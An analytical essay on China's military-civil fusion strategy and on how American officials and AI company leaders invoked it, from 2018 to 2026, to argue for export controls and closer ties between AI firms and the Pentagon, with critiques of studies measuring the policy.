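# China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy in American Arguments for Closer Ties between AI Companies and the Military

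## China's military-civil fusion policy, from its origins to 2026

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of joining the country's civilian and defense economies so that each serves the other. It has been a national strategy since 2015. Since 2018 American officials have cited it when urging technology companies to work more closely with the Pentagon, and leaders of AI companies have made similar arguments based on competition with China. According to *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?* in *Foreign Affairs*, some Western policymakers have started to wonder whether the United States needs its own version. Judging whether China's system gives the United States a good reason to bind its AI companies to its military requires first understanding what the Chinese policy is, where it came from and how much of it is still in force.

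### From a closed arms industry to a national strategy

Military-civil fusion is meant to undo a separation between the arms industry and civilian industry that the Party itself created. In the 1950s China copied the Soviet arms industry. Ministries in Beijing ran the weapons factories, which had their own research institutes, suppliers and schools, and secrecy rules kept civilian industry out. From 1964 Mao Zedong, who feared an attack by the United States or the Soviet Union, built new arms plants in the mountains of the interior and moved existing ones there, a program known as the Third Front. The plants were harder to bomb but far from ports, customers and other engineers. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) describes the years from 1949 to the early 1980s as a permanent war footing that crippled economic development.

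Starting in 1978, Deng Xiaoping reversed the priorities. His slogan was *junmin jiehe* ("combining the military and the civilian"), which in practice meant having arms factories make consumer goods. Changhong, a radar plant in Sichuan, became one of the country's largest makers of televisions. This defense conversion shifted capacity from the arms industry to civilian production but brought very little civilian technology into the arms industry.

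The Gulf War of 1991 persuaded Chinese strategists that the military also needed to draw on civilian industry. Under Jiang Zemin the Party adopted the idea of "locating military potential in civilian capabilities", and in 1998 it created a General Armaments Department to separate weapons procurement from production. Hu Jintao's government opened weapons licenses to private firms in 2005, and from 2007 Hu spoke of "fusion". Lafferty, in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, calls the steps before Xi Jinping piecemeal and attributes some of the leaders' caution to their unfamiliarity with what they were trying to do.

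Chinese leaders persisted partly to save money. They believed that the Soviet Union had ruined itself by trying to match American military spending, and they wanted a modern People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Party's armed forces, without the same expense. In May 2016 the head of a defense finance institute said that state money alone could no longer support major advances. Another reason was that the source of new technology had changed. Chinese analysts regularly claim that over 80 percent of the technologies in leading powers' military equipment are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. A writer in the Party journal *Qiushi*, whom Lafferty quotes, called defense science the "locomotive" of technological revolutions in the 20th century and observed that disruptive change now usually starts in the civilian sector, as it has with AI. In its national AI plan of July 2017, the government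 set out to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030 and promised to turn corporate and civilian advances to military use.

Xi, who took power in 2012, told PLA delegates at the annual session of the legislature in March 2015 that fusion was now a national strategy. The Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, ratified the decision a year later. Earlier reforms had concentrated on weapons development, services for the troops, training and mobilization, and Xi extended the policy to the sea, space and cyberspace.

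Before 2017, nobody was really in charge of military-civil fusion. A 2010 guideline spread responsibility over at least 20 institutions. A coordinating group that first met in 2012 brought together officials from 23 military and civilian departments, but they all held the same rank, so none could overrule another. In January 2017 the Party created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development. Xi chaired it himself, so officials could not ignore it as easily as they could a department of the industry ministry. Every province then set up its own commission with a standing office.

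### The instruments

A private company in China needs licenses to sell to the PLA. The licensing system is meant to protect secrets while letting new suppliers into a market still dominated by ten defense state-owned enterprises, the conglomerates that build most Chinese weapons. The company must show that it can guard classified information, meet military quality standards and qualify as an equipment contractor. It also needs a production license for weapons on a state list. According to Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*, only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval in 2019.

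Government-backed investment funds address a different obstacle, which is that military revenue arrives slowly. Officials invest public money first, hoping private investors will follow them into dual-use firms. By 2019, various authorities had announced funds worth an estimated hundreds of billions of yuan. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, cautioned in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (2019) that it was hard to establish how much the funds had actually invested.

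The defense universities supply people and research. Seven of them, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the industry ministry and have long trained engineers for the arms industry. Military-civil fusion also brings in universities with no such history. Tsinghua University, often described as China's MIT, has committed to carrying out the policy in AI. The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has supported research at Tsinghua on how humans and machines can operate together.

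Joint laboratories put company engineers and defense researchers in one organization, so that military needs can shape a technology before it becomes a product. Baidu, the search and AI company, set one up with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense company, to apply big data, AI and cloud computing to military command and control.

Shared standards are another of the policy's instruments. If military and commercial radios use the same connectors, test procedures and data formats, the PLA can buy commercial parts without modification, and the manufacturer does not need a second production line. Without common standards, a firm licensed to sell to the PLA may have products that do not fit military equipment.

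To see how these measures work together, suppose that a Hangzhou firm with sixty employees makes software for highway authorities that identifies vehicles in drone footage. A government-backed fund buys a stake. The firm moves into one of the more than 30 industrial demonstration bases that the government had set up by 2022, and receives tax breaks and subsidies there. Its managers apply for the secrecy qualification, which requires them to close off part of the office, vet the staff who will work in it and wait for inspectors. Quality auditors then review the firm. If it passes, the PLA's equipment authorities register it as a contractor.

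The managers can now look for work on the PLA's online procurement site, which opened in January 2015. It listed more than 1,000 projects for competitive bidding in each of the next two years. They might find a notice for target-recognition software. They could bid alone or join a defense state-owned enterprise that already builds the drone and needs a subcontractor. If they win, a military representative supervises the work. Liao and Arostegui report that by 2022 about 80 percent of these representatives were civilians on contract to the military. Development normally takes two years for a general project and three for a key one.

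The managers in this example chose to continue at each step. Kania found in 2019 that not all Chinese technology companies were eager for military work, but doubted that any could refuse it the way an American company can.

### American models

Much of this resembles American practice because Chinese planners studied it. In the mid-1990s, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a report on civil-military integration, the general term for defense and commercial industry sharing technology, people, facilities and money. Chinese specialists concluded from the report, and from American reforms of the period, that a military can save money by buying from the commercial economy. They still cite the report, and Kania recalls people in Beijing bringing it up unprompted.

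The institutions have American counterparts too. Chinese commentators have described the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission as a response to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. In Shenzhen, the Science and Technology Commission set up a "rapid response small group" to bring in commercial technology, with early projects in human-machine cooperation and target recognition. Some Chinese reports called it "China's DIUx", after the office the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from startups. Chinese military researchers routinely speak of American military-civil fusion and tend to regard it as more mature than China's.

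Kania distinguishes between the American and Chinese systems. The American ties between government, universities and companies developed over decades, beginning in the Second World War, whereas Chinese officials are trying to build something comparable quickly and by plan, from Beijing down to the city governments. The Chinese policy also reaches further than the Pentagon's partnerships with companies. E-commerce firms have supplied the PLA Air Force with delivery drones, and commercial shipping companies have joined drills for moving troops by sea, which would matter in a landing on Taiwan. Even so, China borrowed from the American system, which is awkward for anyone who presents fusion as a Chinese invention that America must now copy.

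### The phrase disappears

For a few years the Chinese government publicized the policy by publishing plans, holding trade fairs and encouraging open research. Foreign governments read this material too. According to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), senior officials in Donald Trump's first administration were citing fusion by the end of the decade to justify a broad range of measures against China.

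Chinese authorities began to censor the term "military-civil fusion" in 2019, according to *National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023). That year's government work report, the premier's annual address to the legislature, was the last to include it, and Xi seems not to have used it in public since. The 14th Five-Year Plan outline of March 2021 left it out. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies were also obscuring the name of a state investment fund that specializes in dual-use technology.

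It was replaced by the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities," which Xi had first used in 2017 at a meeting of the fusion commission. Cheung shortens this to national strategic integration. In five major Chinese media and defense outlets, Cheung counted an average of fewer than 20 articles a year containing the phrase between 2017 and 2021, and 127 in the first nine months of 2023. The increase followed a March 2023 speech in which Xi discussed the idea with military delegates to the legislature.

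National strategic integration covers more than fusion did. Xi's priorities in the speech included joint research on strategic projects, emerging technologies and a sturdier defense industry, all of which would have fit under fusion. He also called for larger strategic reserves, strategic infrastructure, closer coordination of economic and defense construction, and support for the PLA's goals for 2027, its centenary. An official who might have asked under fusion whether a civilian drone maker could sell to the army must now also ask whether the country's ports, stockpiles, supply chains and laboratories would hold up in a war. Cheung links the change to Xi's shift in priorities from economic growth toward national security, and to what Chinese commanders have learned from Russia's war in Ukraine.

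Outsiders can know only so much about the program, which Cheung calls a "black box". The account above rests largely on one speech and the writings of PLA scholars. One of those scholars, He Kun of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2023 that the fusion commission was responsible for designing and supervising the new system.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

On March 13, 2026, the government released the outline of its plan for 2026 to 2030. In the Chinese text of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), Chapter 56 is titled after national strategic integration. The chapter does not use the phrase *junmin ronghe* (military-civil fusion). It does use the word *ronghe* (fusion), but now for combining "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for high-technology industry, with "new-type combat capabilities".

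The 15th Five-Year Plan makes familiar promises of common military and civilian standards, better management of equipment purchasing, shared facilities and closer coordination between military and civilian planning. All major infrastructure is to meet defense requirements. The plan also promises to improve a "green channel" for *min can jun*, the entry of civilian technology into military use. In Chinese administration, a green channel is a fast track past the normal procedure. EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, has only "the channel for military adoption," so its readers would miss the offer of a fast track.

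Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* simply treats the chapter as one on military-civil fusion and counts the green channel among the notable additions. The channel also suggests that civilian firms have trouble entering the system, since there would be little need for it if entry were easy.

### Retreat or concealment

The missing phrase could mean that China has backed away from the policy. Two five-year plans in a row have omitted the phrase, and Chinese officials treat such documents as instructions. Most provinces dropped it from their own plans too. Shandong's previous plan had a section on fusion, but in the next one the term appeared only in the name of a zone in Qingdao. A Military-Civil Fusion Development Law has circulated in draft since 2018, but the government has never published it. Cheung wrote in a 2023 brief that Beijing had "shelved" the policy by the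 end of the 2010s.

Martinson (2026) lays out much of this evidence in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* but rejects the conclusion that China has abandoned the strategy. The Party kept the strategy in its charter in the 2022 revision. The provincial commissions still exist, and Shandong's was active in 2025. Guangdong province listed a forthcoming five-year plan for the "deep development" of fusion in an appendix to its 2021 plan, but has never released it. A Qingdao laboratory founded by civilian scientists and the PLA Navy Submarine Academy removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its research on undersea warfare. Martinson also found a staff member at a deep-sea research institute in Hainan whose duties include "work related to military-civil fusion and protecting classified information."

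Martinson also warns against inferring policy from omissions at all. The 13th Five-Year Plan outline had a section on defending China's maritime claims, the 14th had none, and the 15th has one again. Chinese pressure on the Philippines reached its highest level yet during the period of the 14th plan.

The case that China has concealed the policy is stronger than the case that it has shelved it, mainly because the offices responsible for it remain. Governments do not usually keep commissions and staff in place for a policy they have given up, and the central commission now has a larger role. Even Cheung, who writes of shelving, lists the fusion strategy among the components of national strategic integration. Some of Martinson's inferences are less secure. Martinson concludes from the Guangdong appendix that a secret national plan "almost certainly" exists, which is plausible but goes well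 beyond what one line in one province's document shows. The surviving offices are evidence that the policy continues, but they do not show how much technology reaches the PLA through it.

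## How American officials and AI companies came to cite China's policy, 2018 to 2026

American officials first cited military-civil fusion as a reason to sell China less technology. About a year later, during a dispute over Google, it became an argument for American companies to work with the Pentagon. When AI companies loosened their rules on military work in 2024 and 2025, their leaders talked about competition with China but rarely mentioned fusion.

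### From export controls to a legal duty

On July 11, 2018, Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, gave a speech at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, titled *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* (Ford 2018). He explained that when the U.S. government lets a company sell sensitive equipment abroad, it usually relies on promises that the buyer will use the equipment for a stated civilian purpose and will not pass it on. Ford called such safeguards "barriers" and said that China was deliberately removing its own under a policy that Xi Jinping personally oversaw. If China had access to a technology and officials there thought it useful to the military, he said, the military would get it "pretty much no matter what".

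Ford cautiously concluded that Washington might have to re-examine its export controls, though some sensitive technologies were also available from non-American suppliers. Ford also acknowledged that the American nuclear industry, whose share of the world market had fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent in 30 years, wanted Chinese customers. Ford's main example was China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company that American prosecutors indicted in 2016 for conspiring to obtain nuclear technology illegally. That case involved evading the licensing system, so it gives grounds for distrusting Chinese buyers but does not show a licensed civilian product passing to the PLA. Eight days after the talk, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusation "entirely groundless and irresponsible" (Majumdar 2018).

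Vice President Mike Pence gave a broader speech on China that October at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) accused Chinese security agencies of stealing American technology, including military blueprints, and said the Party was using the stolen technology to turn "plowshares into swords". He did not mention military-civil fusion. He asked Google only to stop developing Dragonfly, an app that he said would strengthen Chinese censorship.

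A year later, in *US-China Affairs*, Pence (2019) named the policy, calling it "military-civilian fusion," and said that private, state-owned and foreign firms in China all had to give the military their technology. He was describing a legal obligation, whereas Ford had predicted what Chinese officials would do with technology they could reach. Pence still did not ask American firms to work for the Pentagon. The companies he criticized were Nike and the National Basketball Association, for their silence on Hong Kong.

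In January 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience that technology firms should get rich from business in China but had to help counter the security dangers, according to The Washington Times (2020). He referred to military-civil fusion and said that Chinese companies and researchers had a legal duty to share technology with the PLA. That March, Ford wrote in an essay on the New Paradigms Forum site that the policy left "no one within Beijing's reach any choice but to comply". Specialists disagree about whether Chinese law imposes so broad a duty.

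Officials used all of this to argue for restrictions. The State Department published a page titled *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, and in May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the policy. The Biden administration dropped much of the rhetoric but restricted technology further, barring sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

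### Google, Maven and the Beijing laboratory

The argument that American companies should help their own military grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to have software identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, which analysts had been watching themselves. Google supplied some of the AI. When its role became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

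Six months before that, Google had announced an AI research center in Beijing. Critics soon compared the center with Google's decision on Maven, although the employees who opposed Maven were objecting to war, not choosing China over the United States.

American officials criticized Google's work in China most prominently at a Senate hearing on March 14, 2019. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that at least indirectly benefited the Chinese government. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, answered that he had not heard the word "refuse" but that there was "a lack of willingness". *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), from Hawley's office, includes a transcript of the reply by General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's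 most senior officer. Dunford says that "indirect" may understate the matter and that Google's work is "more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military". Neither Shanahan nor Dunford mentioned military-civil fusion in the exchange or gave an example of Google technology that had reached the Chinese military.

President Trump then tweeted that Google was helping China's military "but not the U.S.", and he and Dunford later met the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. In July the investor Peter Thiel called Google's conduct "treasonous" and asked the FBI and CIA to investigate. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin rejected the accusation, saying that he and Trump had found no evidence that Google was working with the Chinese government or military, according to *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China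 tech collaboration* (Su, 2019).

Thiel set out the full argument in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, published in the New York Times on August 1 (Thiel 2019). He began by claiming that AI is a military technology. He then cited the Party's constitution, to which Xi had added "civil-military fusion" in 2017, and said that this principle "mandates that all research done in China be shared with the People's Liberation Army". On that reading, the PLA would get anything Google discovered in Beijing, while the Pentagon would get nothing. The constitution does list fusion among China's development strategies, but it has no rule about sharing research, so the mandate is Thiel's own interpretation.

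Thiel also had a stake in the outcome as a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and later became the main supplier of Maven's software. Gizmodo criticized the article for leaving out his business interests. Even if he was right about the Beijing laboratory, Google could have closed it and still declined to work on Maven. Thiel gave no evidence that the Pentagon needed Google to do the work well, so he did not show that the company should have stayed with Maven.

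### A commission and a procurement office

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chair and Robert Work, who had created Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, as vice chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission mentioned military-civil fusion but focused on the wider competition with China. It warned that China intended to overtake the United States in AI within a decade and had the resources and talent to try.

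The commission recommended policies of both restriction and cooperation. The restrictions were tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, meant to keep China at least two generations behind in advanced chips. For cooperation, it wanted an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, more purchases from commercial firms, federal spending on non-defense AI research of $32 billion a year by 2026, and a new academy to train technologists for government. It said this was no time for abstract objections to industrial policy, and cited the interstate highways that Dwight Eisenhower had persuaded Congress to fund. Several commissioners held senior posts at Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They knew the technology well, but their employers sold or hoped to sell computing services to the government and so stood to gain from the advice.

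In *Unit X* (2024), Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff argue that Washington and Silicon Valley have to work together more closely if the United States is to deter China, and that the Pentagon must learn to buy at commercial speed. Both had helped run DIUx, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. Shah had flown F-16s over Iraq with a pocket computer strapped to his leg, because its moving map was better than the jet's. At an air base in Qatar, the two found officers planning the refueling of warplanes on a whiteboard. A small team replaced the whiteboard with software in a few months.

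Their best evidence, though, is about the Pentagon. The Air Force was planning refueling on a whiteboard in Qatar, which was a problem regardless of what China did. The example also suggests a different diagnosis from Thiel's, because the obstacle was the military's purchasing system, which more patriotic engineers would not have fixed.

### The AI companies change their rules

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. Most of the other changes came within a few weeks that autumn.

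Meta moved first, opening its Llama models on November 4 to American national security agencies and their contractors, although its terms prohibited military use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models and that American ones should prevail. He did not mention fusion. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers with ties to the PLA had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. This was a very clear example of what Ford had warned about, since Meta had let anyone download the model. An official who followed Ford would have concluded that Meta should stop releasing such models, rather than also let the American military use them.

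Anthropic announced on November 7 that Palantir and Amazon would provide its Claude models to American intelligence and defense agencies. The companies justified this by citing how quickly Claude could analyze large amounts of data, not by citing China. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. These partners described an accelerating race between the United States and China and warned that the United States could lose its technological edge, but they too did not mention military-civil fusion.

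On February 4, 2025, Google dropped the pledge it had made after Project Maven not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. They did not mention China or military-civil fusion. That July, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

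Venture capital investment in American defense startups also grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to around $3 billion, according to figures from Crunchbase, a business database, cited in Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*. This money gives companies a reason to seek military work whether or not their leaders worry about China, so their statements about China are weak evidence of why they changed course.

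Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the case for closer ties in terms of what engineers owe their country. In *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, he complains that Silicon Valley's best engineers have worked on consumer apps when they could have strengthened the military. He says that America's adversaries will not pause to debate the ethics of military AI. He takes his model from American history, however, and wants to revive the partnership between scientists and the state during the Second World War.

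Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written the most about the limits of the argument for military use of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. He defended the chip controls again in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he supported using AI for national defense except in ways that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance. He argues from autocracy and competition rather than military-civil fusion. Within weeks of the second essay, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such limits on Claude's use.

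### What each conclusion requires

Americans have drawn three conclusions from the premise that China's civilian industry strengthens its military: that Washington should restrict China's access to technology, that American firms should help their own military, and that the United States should copy parts of China's system. Speakers often treat these as one argument, but a person can accept any one and reject the others.

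To justify restricting a technology, an official has to show that it has a good chance of reaching the PLA if sold for civilian use in China, that China could not easily buy or build it without American suppliers, and that the military harm outweighs the lost trade and research. Fusion is directly relevant to the first point. Whether Google works for the Pentagon is not relevant to any of them. The legal duty that Pence and Pompeo described would strengthen the case but is not essential, because a Chinese company that willingly sells to the PLA does the same damage as one acting under orders.

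Persuading American firms to help the military depends mostly on facts about the United States. The Pentagon must need something from these firms that it cannot get as well elsewhere, their reluctance must be a real obstacle, and the military benefit must outweigh the objections that Google's employees raised. China matters because a stronger rival makes the need more urgent, but the PLA would be just as dangerous if state laboratories had built all of its AI and fusion had never existed. That may be why company leaders could leave fusion out of their statements without weakening them.

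Advocates of copying China have much more to prove. They would have to show that fusion delivers technology to the PLA better than the American system delivers it to the Pentagon, that the advantage comes from something the United States lacks, and that Congress could adopt that feature without giving the government a one-party state's power over companies. Ford, Pence and Pompeo offered no evidence for any of this. They described the policy's purpose and the coercive power behind it, but governments often fail to get what they order. Their account also makes fusion a poor model, because if it works by forcing companies to obey, a voluntary American version would lack that force.

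None of these officials and executives proposed adopting military-civil fusion by name. Schmidt's commission came closest by calling for industrial policy, but most of its proposals had American precedents.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The main current example of restriction is the 1260H list, named after a section of a defense law. In 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to identify companies controlled by China's military and security forces, along with others that contribute to the defense industry. The Pentagon published the latest version on June 8, 2026. An earlier version, released months before, was withdrawn without explanation (The Straits Times, *China 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies*, 2026). The latest list names 188 entities that, in the Pentagon's view, contribute to military-civil fusion (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD,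 and Unitree*, 2026). The previous year's list had 134. The additions include Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's leading AI developers, the carmaker BYD and the robotics company Unitree.

Being on the list brings no direct sanctions, but it limits what the Pentagon can buy. Since June 30 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign new contracts with listed companies or the subsidiaries they control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision*. From 2027 the ban should also cover their products when the Pentagon buys them through other suppliers. The list does not address Ford's worry about what China gets from America, because an American firm may still sell to Alibaba unless some other rule forbids it. Much of the harm to listed companies is to their reputations, and Alibaba told a court that it was losing American backers.

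The Pentagon says it listed Alibaba because the company is affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned assets, and because it contributes to the defense industry through an affiliation with the industry ministry. According to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026), Alibaba says that it has an independent board, no relationship with the commission and no military certification or license, and that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote. If regulation by the ministry were enough, the Pentagon could list almost any technology company in China. The lack of a license also supports Alibaba's case, although an unlicensed company could still help the military in other ways.

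*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a statement to the newspaper in which Alibaba denied being "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Baidu said there was "no credible justification" for its listing. Baidu's denial is harder to accept because it has a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group. The laboratory is evidence of military work, though it does not show how much of Baidu's technology the PLA has received.

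China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. Reuters' *Beijing 'strongly dissatisfied' with Pentagon move against China tech firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied". On June 22 China announced sanctions on 10 American military-related companies.

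The companies have had some success in court. WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won a preliminary injunction on August 7, and the Pentagon took it off the list in November. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) notes that the judge would allow a new designation if the Pentagon accurately explained its evidence. DJI, the drone maker, lost a similar case in 2025 and has appealed. Alibaba is still on the list but won a ruling on a side issue in October. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Jose told the government to stop enforcing a rule that barred the Pentagon from doing business with firms that lobby for Alibaba, so the company can hire lobbyists again.

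## What studies from 2021 to 2026 found about China's system

In a January 2021 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials were treating the fusion of China's civilian and defense economies as an accomplished fact when it was still an aspiration. They thought Chinese leaders talked about fusion so forcefully because earlier reforms had stalled. According to official Chinese commentary, the country was only beginning to move from "initial fusion to deep fusion", and Chinese experts still ranked the United States as the most fused country.

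Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Most of these companies had auxiliary roles. The licenses military suppliers needed could cost up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and take years to get. Companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, could not get them, which excluded many of China's leading technology firms. Commercial work also often paid better than defense work.

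Kania and Laskai counted over 35 state investment funds created since 2015, with an expected total of $68.5 billion. But officials often announce the amount they hope to raise, and some funds do not spend what they have. It was also unclear how much of the money went back to state-owned defense companies.

The 2 percent estimate counts companies, not the value of what they supply, and a few good suppliers can matter a great deal. Kania and Laskai saw early successes for the policy in drones, robotics, rockets and small satellites. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a congressional commission that fusion was an important part of China's strategy to catch up with the United States.

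### Can Beijing order companies to help?

Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), replied to Kania and Laskai in 2021. She argued that one-party rule lets Beijing demand help that companies cannot refuse. If she is right, the PLA could get more help from companies in an emergency than the number with military contracts suggests.

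People who make this argument often cite the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Article 7, in the English wording in Canadian parliamentary records on openparliament.ca, says every organization and citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with" the intelligence agencies as the law provides. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, summarizes the law as allowing intelligence departments to require "necessary" help from any relevant organization or citizen. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended", which gives foreign companies good reason to worry. But a duty to help intelligence agencies does not obviously require a company to develop software for the PLA or give it every useful invention.

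American officials blurred this distinction. In March 2020 a senior official told reporters that Chinese partners in joint ventures had to share useful technologies with the PLA "under penalty of law". The official did not name a law at that point, according to the transcript, the U.S. State Department's *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020). When a reporter later asked about Huawei, the telecommunications company, the official cited the intelligence law and a national security law, and said that together they compelled any Chinese person or entity to work with the security and intelligence services. The official's example was handing over data, not sharing technology with the armed forces.

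The official also said there was a "huge difference" between the American and Chinese approaches, because the United States gives assurances that it will not divert dual-use technology to military use and China breaks such norms. The official did not claim that China's system works better. When a reporter asked for a concrete example of fusion, the official described a small nuclear reactor that the Chinese military had been working on and then handed to China General Nuclear Power, the company Ford had cited in 2018. The reactor might have military uses, for instance on a floating power plant in the South China Sea, but the technology had moved from the military to a civilian company.

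Kania and Laskai found no statute that makes participation in fusion compulsory. The 2015 National Security Law gives companies and citizens a general duty to safeguard national security, and a 1997 defense law allows punishment of those who refuse their defense obligations. Both are vague enough for officials to interpret broadly. But Chinese experts complained that fusion had too little legal backing, and the legislature had been considering a law to promote it since 2012, which suggests that existing law was not enough to compel participation.

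They agreed with Weinstein that the Party does not need a law to take a technology from a company, but they doubted that it did so routinely and gave examples of companies resisting. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi delivered it on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring program. These cases show that Chinese companies can stall, but they involve civilian agencies asking for data. A company might be less willing to stall if the PLA asked for help during a crisis over Taiwan.

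Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a different answer to Weinstein, arguing that compulsion destroys the trust that lasting cooperation needs. If officials order a company to hand over its image-recognition software, the PLA gets a working copy, but it also needs the company's engineers to adapt the software to its cameras, fix errors and retrain it when the enemy changes its camouflage. Engineers working under orders can do the minimum, and other companies that hear about it may hide their best work. Coercion is therefore more useful for obtaining existing technology than for developing new technology over many years. Weinstein's point remains important for emergencies, but it does not show that China has the better system for producing military technology.

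### Ding's comparison

In April 2025 Ding published a measure of civil-military integration in China and the United States. He scored each country from 1 to 4 on each of four channels linking its civilian and defense sectors, then averaged the scores. The American average was nearly three times China's.

Since the scale runs only from 1 to 4, that ratio puts China near the bottom and the United States in the upper half. It does not mean that three times as much technology moves between the sectors in America. The scores are grades, so the ranking is more meaningful than the ratio, which depends on how the grades are numbered. If the same four grades ran from 0 to 3, the ratio would be even larger.

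One of the underlying indicators is how often defense patents cite civilian ones. American defense patents cite an average of 9.3 civilian patents each, compared with 2.9 for Chinese ones. A citation suggests that the military invention draws on civilian work, so the figures suggest a closer connection in the United States. But American applicants must disclose earlier inventions they know are relevant, which tends to make their citation lists longer. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) warns more generally that patent statistics also reflect government incentives and the structure of the patent system. These differences could explain some of the gap.

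China does better on other indicators, such as the rate at which laboratories transfer their technology, where it is not behind. This does not show in an overall average, so anyone hoping to learn from China would be better off starting with the individual indicators.

Ding's investment comparison shows how much can depend on a few assumptions. He starts with $17.5 billion a year on the Chinese side and multiplies it by 25 percent three times:

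$17.5 billion × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = about $273 million

He rounds this to $250 million and compares it with $4 billion a year from an American program for small businesses, which gives the United States a lead of 16 to 1. But only about half of the $4 billion comes from the Defense Department, and counting only that half reduces the lead to 8 to 1, or a little over 7 to 1 without the rounding.

The result depends even more on the three discounts. Kania and Laskai give good reasons to reduce the headline figures, but multiplying by a quarter three times leaves less than 2 percent of the original. Multiplying by a half each time instead would put China's figure at about $2.2 billion, slightly more than the Defense Department's share of the American program. The calculation is a useful warning against taking Chinese announcements at face value, but it doesn't show that the United States invests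 more.

Ding also uses the Soviet Union to show how poor indicators can mislead analysts. The Soviet government could order any factory to serve the army, so its economy looked thoroughly integrated on paper. An analyst who counted ministries, decrees and budgets would have missed the secrecy that kept military technology out of civilian factories. Analysts who count fusion commissions and announced funds in China risk making the same mistake.

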